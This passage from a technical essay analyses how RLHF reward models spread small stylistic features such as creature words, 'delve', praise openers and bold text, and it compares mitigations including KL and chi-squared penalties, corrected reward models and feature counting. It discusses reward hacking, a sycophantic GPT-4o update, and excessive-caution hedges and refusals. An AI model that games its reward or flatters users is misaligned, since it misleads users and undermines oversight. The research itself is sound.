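Even the far larger rise under the Nerdy personality could be hard to detect in an average KL divergence. If the word went from appearing in 0.1% of Nerdy responses to 4%, the divergence on those prompts would be at least about 0.11 nats. If Nerdy prompts made up 2.5% of the prompts used to measure divergence, matching the Nerdy share of ChatGPT's responses, that minimum would add less than 0.003 nats to the average.

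Sampling noise would easily hide changes of this size. If responses varied as much as in Amini and colleagues' GPT-2 experiment, a developer would need roughly 50 million responses to reduce the standard error to half of 0.001 nats. But counting the word in 10,000 responses from each model would usually reveal the increase, since about 10 responses would contain it before and 27 or 28 after.

A small test can miss the word too. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*, a forum post written before OpenAI's explanation, describes an hour spent trying to get five GPT models to talk about goblins. Asked ten times for a creature beginning with G, GPT-5.5 answered "giraffe" every time. When the author asked the models, without a system prompt, what they would like to discuss about fantasy and adventure, only 2 of 50 responses mentioned goblins. The author took the results as evidence against reinforcement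 learning as the cause.

One-word answers are too short to contain metaphors, though, and if a word appears in 0.275% of responses, a sample of 50 responses has only about a 13% chance of containing it. The same post quotes Arena confirming the rise in creature words from its own much larger traffic.

The case shows that rewarding a small wording choice can spread it through a major product without standard metrics detecting the change. OpenAI's checks had missed a change in style before. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a GPT-4o update that made the model overly validating. Standard evaluations and preference signals failed to catch the problem, and OpenAI withdrew the update in 2025.

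The goblin case is weaker evidence about KL penalties. OpenAI doesn't say whether these training runs used one, so we can't conclude that the increase occurred despite a penalty. The 175% increase is also a difference between ChatGPT before and after a launch, not between a policy and its reference model. And nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that goblins appeared in nearly every response. Raising a word's frequency from 0.1% of responses to all of them would require 6.9 nats of KL divergence, which is much harder to overlook.

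### Other overused words

Researchers have looked for a similar cause behind "delve", "intricate" and other words that suddenly became common in scientific writing. Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, identified 21 words that became much more frequent in biomedical abstracts between 2020 and 2024 and that GPT-3.5 used more than human authors did. They found that these words were much less common in every text collection they checked, including Wikipedia and news, than in GPT-3.5's writing. The words were also not especially common in any one variety of English.

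They also measured how well two versions of Llama 2 predicted a set of abstracts. The assistant version predicted GPT-3.5's rewrites better than the human originals, while the base version predicted them slightly worse. This is consistent with fine-tuning or preference training as the source, but the measurement covers every difference between the rewrites and the originals, not just the 21 words. An experiment with human raters was inconclusive, partly because people seemed to have become wary of "delve".

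Juzek and Ward's follow-up, *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025), tested the effect more directly. They gave the first halves of 9,853 abstracts to the base and assistant versions of a small Llama 3.2 model and compared the continuations. "Underscore" rose from 4.3 uses per million words in the base model to 124.9 in the assistant, and "nuanced" rose from 0.6 to 51.4. The 80-fold increase for "nuanced" is very imprecise because the base model produced the word only once or twice, but it produced "underscore" about 10 times, compared with about 275 for the assistant.

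The assistant had also gone through other training, including instruction tuning, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of preference training. Juzek and Ward therefore tested whether people prefer these words. They had the assistant version write many abstracts from the same notes, then selected 30 pairs of similar length in which one abstract used far more of the favored words. Their participants came from countries in the Global South, where AI companies often recruit raters. Of the 4,039 ratings left after exclusions, 52.4% favored the abstract with more of the words.

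That preference is slight, and the evidence for it is weaker than the reported significance suggests. The main test treats every rating as independent, although each person rated up to 20 pairs. A second model in the study accounts for differences between people and between pairs. Its figures imply a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so 52.4% is not clearly different from 50%. When the word-rich abstract contained "nuanced", the word with the largest increase, people chose that abstract only 46.6% of the time.

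If the preference is real, training could still amplify it considerably. Under the usual statistical model for comparisons, winning 52.4% of the time corresponds to a score difference of about 0.1 points. If β is 0.1, the optimal policy would multiply the odds of the favored version by 2.6, close to the increase in mentions of goblins after GPT-5.1. The 29-fold rise in "underscore" would require a β of about 0.03, even if that one word accounted for the whole preference.

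Many overused words together could noticeably increase KL divergence. If the chance of "underscore" were the same at every word, raising it from the base model's rate to the assistant's would require about 0.15 nats over a 500-word response. Twenty independent words with similar increases would require about 3 nats. Juzek and Ward found 814 words that the assistant used significantly more than the base model, so the total might well be large enough to detect.

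*Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026) extends the argument from words to a construction, the emphatic correction "not X but Y". It suggests that models learned the pattern from marketing copy and motivational posts, and that human raters then probably did the most to reinforce it. Its evidence is the research on single words, where the cause is still uncertain.

Wu and colleagues reviewed the evidence up to October 1, 2026, and found few measurements that would allow a fair comparison of the newest models. They note that OpenAI published examples in September of how GPT-6 Sol and Luna were meant to avoid stock terminology and awkward phrasing, but these were selected examples and don't show how often the models still write that way.

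## Measures aimed at the features themselves

OpenAI dealt with the creature words by removing the reward that favored them and filtering its training data. Developers can correct the judge once they know which feature is spreading. Until then, they can strengthen the KL penalty or replace it with another measure of drift.

### A larger β

Raising β requires no knowledge of the feature, but it also limits improvements in true quality. Suppose again that the judge adds 0.5 points for opening with praise, which has a base rate of 10%, and that true quality is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.2 points. The optimal policy then changes with β as follows.

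| β | Responses opening with praise | Gain in true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 94% | 0.40 points |
| 0.2 | 58% | 0.20 points |
| 0.5 | 23% | 0.08 points |
| 1 | 15% | 0.04 points |

At β = 0.5, the policy loses four fifths of the improvement and still praises users more than twice as often as the reference model. No value of β returns the praise rate to 10%, because the factor exp(b/β) in the odds formula is always above 1.

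### Other measures of drift

Chi-squared divergence averages the ratio of policy probability to reference probability, rather than its logarithm as KL does, and subtracts 1. If the reference model produces a feature with probability p, and a policy adds that feature to every response but changes nothing else, the chi-squared divergence is 1/p − 1, while the KL divergence is log(1/p).

The case for chi-squared comes from Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*. They assume that the judge's score has a positive correlation r with true reward on the reference model's responses. They define reward hacking as optimizing the score until true reward falls below the reference model's, and prove that

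gain in true reward / σ_true ≥ (1/r) · [ gain in score / σ_score − √( (1 − r²) · χ² ) ]

where each σ is a standard deviation under the reference model. If the right-hand side is positive, the policy must be better than the reference model on average. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore penalize the square root of the chi-squared divergence, which makes the penalty on rare features much less steep.

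| Base rate | KL | Chi-squared | Square root of chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.69 | 1 | 1 |
| 10% | 2.30 | 9 | 3 |
| 1% | 4.61 | 99 | 9.95 |
| 1 in a million | 13.8 | About 1 million | About 1,000 |

A developer chooses a separate coefficient for each measure, so only comparisons within a column matter. When the base rate falls from 10% to 1%, KL divergence doubles, chi-squared rises elevenfold, and the square root of chi-squared slightly more than triples.

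A plain chi-squared penalty limits rare features much more strictly than KL does, but it doesn't help with features that are already common. Suppose a developer sets the penalty so that the praise opener settles at 94% of responses, as it does under KL with β at 0.1. An equally rewarded feature with a base rate of 1% would then settle at about 10%, compared with 60% under KL, while one with a base rate of 25% would appear in every response, compared with 98% under KL.

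With the square root, the policy no longer responds gradually to the bonus. If the judge rewards only the feature, the average bonus and the penalty both grow in proportion to the rise in the feature's rate, so the policy either leaves the feature alone or uses it everywhere. For a penalty coefficient λ and a base rate p, the policy switches when the bonus exceeds λ/√(p(1 − p)), which is 3.3λ at a base rate of 10% and 10λ at 1%.

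Under the theorem, the recommended λ is σ_score · √(1 − r²). With this λ, if the judge scores only one feature and that feature has any positive correlation with true quality, every answer will have it. This is consistent with the theorem because average quality also rises, but the theorem wouldn't help a developer who wanted to keep headers out of most answers.

In their RLHF experiment, Laidlaw and colleagues used a larger reward model as the true reward and reported the median of five runs at the best coefficient for each method. The reference model scored 16.37, the policy with a KL penalty scored 16.81, and the policy with a chi-squared penalty scored 16.94. Without any penalty, the score fell to 9.16. The 0.13-point advantage of chi-squared over KL is smaller than the KL runs' standard deviation of 0.27, although the chi-squared runs varied less. The main results don't include how often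 any feature appeared.

Laidlaw and colleagues also found that the penalty's effect can depend on whether it applies to a policy's choices or to the situations they lead to. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, a policy that gave slightly less insulin than usual stayed close to the reference in its choices, but the patient's glucose went far outside the healthy range. Penalizing unusual situations worked much better in that simulation. The two penalties are equivalent for single chatbot responses, but Laidlaw and colleagues expect them to differ in long conversations, where an early habit can affect everything that follows.

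Some alternatives to KL are worse, such as the limit on total variation distance that Cohen and colleagues considered. If a feature with base rate p is made universal, the total variation distance is 1 − p, which is 0.9 at a base rate of 10% and 0.99 at 1%, so it hardly distinguishes common features from rare ones. Cohen and colleagues prove that under such a limit, only actions that maximize the reward become more likely, even if the reference model is perfectly trustworthy.

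Ackermann and colleagues replaced the KL penalty with gradient regularization, which penalizes large gradients and so favors policies whose reward doesn't change sharply when their weights change slightly. In RLHF with small Qwen 2.5 models, this usually worked better than a KL penalty, especially when the reward model was weak. They also trained policies on math problems with a separate reward for formatting. Without regularization, the policy concentrated on the formatting reward and its accuracy suffered. Gradient regularization prevented this. General-purpose penalties are rarely tested on formatting, but a judge's hidden preference for headers might behave differently from a formatting reward that researchers added deliberately.

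### Correcting the judge

If the judge gives no bonus for a feature, it doesn't matter how little KL divergence the feature requires. The simplest correction is to subtract the bonus from the score of every response that has the feature. This works only if the developer knows the size of the bonus. If the true bonus is 0.5 points and the developer subtracts 0.4, the remaining 0.1 points still raise the frequency of the praise opener from 10% to 23% when β is 0.1.

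*ODIN* tested a correction of this kind for length, subtracting a fixed amount per token. The correction improved the trade-off between length and quality, but less than the paper's main proposal, a reward model with two outputs, or "heads". One head learns to track length and the other quality, and the two are trained so that their sum predicts which response people preferred. An extra training term pushes the quality score's correlation with length towards zero and the length score's towards one. The developer then discards the length head and trains the policy on the quality score.

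With this design, the rank correlation between score and length fell from 0.42 to 0.01, while accuracy on held-out comparisons fell from 70.1% to 69.2%. On comparisons where people had preferred the shorter response, accuracy rose from 39.3% to 45.4%, but the model still chose wrongly more than half the time. Human raters preferred policies trained with the two-head model over policies of similar length trained with an ordinary reward model and a length penalty.

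Zhang and colleagues extended the method to bold text and lists. Every response has a length, but bold text appears in fewer than 2% of the responses in the preference data they used, so a training batch may contain none, which makes the correlation unstable. They solved this by grouping the pairs that contain the format and skipping the correlation term for batches without it.

The table gives each reward model's preference for bold text and its accuracy on RewardBench, which tests whether reward models pick the better of two responses. All figures are percentages. The researchers first removed test pairs in which only one response had bold text or lists.

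| Training method | Prefers bold | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.0 | 98.3 | 71.4 | 83.1 | 85.1 |
| Two heads, no grouping | 56.0 | 84.2 | 63.3 | 75.8 | 81.0 |
| Two heads, with grouping | 54.5 | 98.0 | 72.5 | 83.3 | 88.6 |
| All pairs with bold or lists deleted | 49.0 | 92.2 | 64.4 | 75.5 | 81.4 |

Grouping almost eliminated the bias with little loss of accuracy. The same method reduced the preference for lists from 92.5% to 54%. Deleting the affected pairs also removed the bias, but it discarded 57% of the data and made the reward model worse at everything else.

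A format can keep spreading even when its win rate is near 50%. Suppose a corrected judge adds 0.5 points for bold text on half of all prompts and subtracts 0.5 on the other half, so that bold text's overall win rate is exactly 50%. With a base rate of 10% and β at 0.1, the optimal policy would use bold text in 94% of responses to the first half of the prompts and almost never on the rest, raising the overall rate from 10% to 47%. That would be fine if the judge had learned where bold text helps, but the correlation term doesn't measure whether it has.

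Zhang and colleagues used their corrected model to re-rank existing language models but did not report training a policy with it. A direct test would be to train two policies at the same β, one with the ordinary reward model and one with the corrected one, and count the bold text in each policy's outputs.

Correcting one bias can leave others in place or strengthen them. Zhang and colleagues' paired tests included OffsetBias, a version of FsfairX that other researchers had retrained to remove several biases. Its preference for bold text was 77.5%, down from FsfairX's 95.5%, but its preference for lists was 84%, up from 68.5%. The subtitle of *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), "Single-Axis Bias Mitigations Redirect Optimization Pressure", describes a related danger. A fixed KL budget could cause this, because any divergence the policy no longer uses for bold text becomes available for other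 features.

Newer reward models still need such corrections. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) found that five strong reward models were still biased with respect to length, sycophancy and overconfidence, and also favored the styles of particular language models. They propose a linear correction to the internal signals of a trained reward model that requires only a little labeled data. The correction works for simple biases that come from spurious correlations but works poorly on others. The developer also has to identify a bias before applying the correction.

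### Finding the biases first

He and colleagues applied RewardExplainer, their model for explaining reward scores, to 50 pairs of responses scored by the reward model RM-Mistral-7B, without giving it a list of biases to look for. After testing the explanations by editing responses, they identified six likely biases:

- padding
- polished, expert-sounding language
- repeating the user's own context
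- adding related topics nobody asked about
- assertive wording
- precise statements of uncertainty

Their example of assertive wording only changes "can" to "should" in "You can expect around 70% accuracy". A developer would be unlikely to list that change among the features to check. In a broader analysis, they also found that the reward model favored friendly, validating language, which would include many opening compliments.

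He and colleagues then added each bias to responses that people had rejected and trained three reward models to keep preferring the better response. They compared this with training on the same amount of ordinary preference data. The table shows average scores on RewardHackBench, a benchmark of responses designed to fool reward models.

| Reward model | Original | With ordinary data | With targeted data |
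|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | 70.2 | 74.8 | 77.8 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 70.2 | 76.2 | 78.7 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-1.7B | 76.9 | 77.6 | 78.0 |

Ordinary data accounts for more than half of each improvement. In the benchmark's style category, which is closest to the features discussed here, targeted data did no better than ordinary data for any of the three models. Targeted data had a clearer advantage on a second bias benchmark for FsfairX and RM-Mistral-7B. General judging ability changed by less than two points. The experiments covered only the reward models, so they don't show whether a policy would learn fewer unwanted behaviors.

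The other approach starts from the policy. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, compare responses from a trained policy with responses from the model it started as. Their method has three steps:

1. A network sees one response from the trained policy and several from the original model, and learns a score that picks out the trained policy's response.
2. A sparse autoencoder, a tool that describes a network's internal activity using a small number of active features at a time, splits the score into contributions from separate features.
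3. The researchers flag features that contribute unusually large amounts to a set of responses already labeled as reward hacking.

In theory, the score from the first step equals the log ratio that KL divergence averages, plus a constant for each prompt, so splitting the score into features is a way to break down the KL divergence by feature. When the researchers knew which reward model had trained the policy, the recovered score had a rank correlation of 0.81 to 0.89 with that reward model's scores.

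Beigi and colleagues then trained policies further with a penalty on the flagged features. In a test with a gold reward model, the feature penalty reduced the gap between the proxy and gold scores from 1.86 points to 0.41. With a KL penalty at β = 0.02, the gap was 1.42 points, though a larger β might have narrowed the difference between the two methods.

The flagged features included list-like padding in a test of length bias, and hedges and stock refusal phrases in a test of excessive caution. The method can therefore detect short phrases, although the researchers did not report how often each one appeared before and after the correction. It needs about 100 to 500 labeled examples, so someone must already know what the hacking looks like. The first two steps don't need those labels, and a developer could inspect their results for anything unexpected.

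### Distance in the judge's internal representation

Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, train a reward model to compress each response into an internal representation. Training rewards the model for keeping information that predicts human preferences and penalizes it for keeping anything else. During reinforcement learning, they penalize a response more the farther its representation is from those of the reference model's responses, adjusting the distance for how much the reference responses vary in each direction.

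In tests with four language models, GPT-4 compared policies trained with this distance penalty to policies trained with a KL penalty. Both used the same compressed reward model. On requests for help, GPT-4 chose the distance-penalty policy 51–62% of the time and the KL-penalty policy 13–17%, and the rest were ties. On prompts about harmful topics, the rates were much closer, at 30–33% and 24–28%. GPT-4 favors certain formatting and tones, so some of the advantage could be stylistic.

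This may not stop a common feature, for two reasons. The compression removes only information that doesn't help predict preferences, and people often prefer lists, so it may keep information about them. The distance penalty also has the same weakness as chi-squared. Suppose praise has its own direction in the representation, separate from 100 other directions that vary normally. If 10% of responses open with praise, a response that does so is 3 standard deviations from the average in that direction. But the other 100 directions already put a typical response about 10 units from the center, and praise increases this distance only to about 10.4.

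Miao and colleagues also propose a warning signal, the share of responses that a statistical test marks as outliers at the 1% level. In this example, opening every response with praise would raise that share only from 1% to about 3%. If the base rate of praise were 1% instead, the test would mark nearly every response. In the experiments, GPT-4 counted a response as reward hacking if it was overcautious, missed the request, or was wordy or repetitive, so the results don't show whether the method detects openers or headers.

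### A more cautious reference model

Cohen and colleagues propose changing the reference model. An ordinary reference model can't entirely rule out behavior that the people it imitates would never show. Their pessimistic version gives each action the lowest probability it gets from any model that remains plausible given the data. If three plausible models give an action probabilities of 10%, 6% and 2%, the pessimistic model gives it 2%.

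Probabilities chosen this way usually add up to less than one. In the original design, the remaining probability is the chance that the system asks a person for help. If an accurate model of the trusted people is among the plausible ones, the pessimistic model never gives an action a higher probability than those people do. A policy within a given KL budget of the pessimistic model is then also within that budget of the trusted people.

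This would make some features much harder to spread. If the reference model opens with praise 10% of the time only because of uncertainty about how people behave, and another plausible model puts the rate at 0.1%, the KL divergence needed to make praise universal rises from 2.3 nats to at least 6.9. But if people really open 10% of their answers with praise, every good model of them will put the rate near 10%, and the KL divergence needed stays near 2.3 nats.

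Nobody has a practical way to build such a model, but Cohen and colleagues suggest that a group of separately trained models might approximate the set of plausible ones. They are reluctant to recommend this where mistakes could be catastrophic, because the group might omit an important possibility.

### Counting the features

As with the creature words, counting a feature can reveal a change too small to stand out in the KL figure. If a developer samples 1,000 responses from the policy and 1,000 from the reference model, a rise in opening praise from 10% to 15% would be more than three standard errors, although it requires only 0.012 nats of KL divergence.

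Reporting KL divergence by token position helps locate changes nobody has thought to count. Cohen and colleagues colored each token in their teacher's transcripts by its KL divergence, which made the switch to silence easy to see. Where the divergence is high, listing the tokens that gained the most probability would show whether the change is a new compliment or only a harmless synonym.

Counting works only for features someone has thought of. Software can reduce this problem by comparing the frequency of every word and short phrase in the two sets of responses. With 10,000 phrases and a significance threshold of one in a thousand, about 10 would pass by chance even if nothing had changed, so the developer should check any phrase that passes on a fresh sample.

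A classifier trained to distinguish the policy's responses from the reference model's can detect patterns that don't depend on exact wording. If the policy opens 95% of its responses with praise and the reference model 10%, a classifier given only the opening could identify the source 92.5% of the time, assuming equal numbers from each. The developer would still have to work out which features the classifier relied on and whether they were a problem, since real improvements also make the two models easier to tell apart.

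Developers can also use counts to control training. One of Beigi and colleagues' methods limits how much the flagged features may contribute to the score, and automatically raises a penalty while the policy exceeds that limit. The same approach could, for example, keep the share of responses that open with praise below 15%. The penalty would rise until it offset enough of the judge's bonus for praise to meet the limit, so the developer wouldn't need to know the size of the bonus in advance.

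The measures differ in what they require beforehand and in how closely researchers have tested them on features carried by a few tokens.

| Measure | What the developer must know or have | Closest test on such a feature |
|---|---|---|
| Larger β | Nothing about the feature | None; the sweep in *ODIN* measured length |
| Chi-squared penalty | The correlation between score and true quality, to set the coefficient by the theorem | None; the RLHF test measured overall reward |
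| Gradient regularization | Nothing about the feature | A deliberate formatting reward in math training |
| Two-head reward model | The feature and a way to count it | Bold text and lists, in reward models only |
| RewardExplainer | Which of the discovered preferences are errors | Assertive wording among the biases it found; no policy trained |
| IR³ | 100–500 labeled examples of reward hacking | Hedges and refusal phrases, within a test of excessive caution |
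| Distance in the judge's representation | A sample of reference responses | None; the tests covered caution, relevance and wordiness |
| Pessimistic reference model | Data from people the developer trusts | None; no practical version exists |
| Counting | The features, or software to suggest them | Creature words in OpenAI's models |
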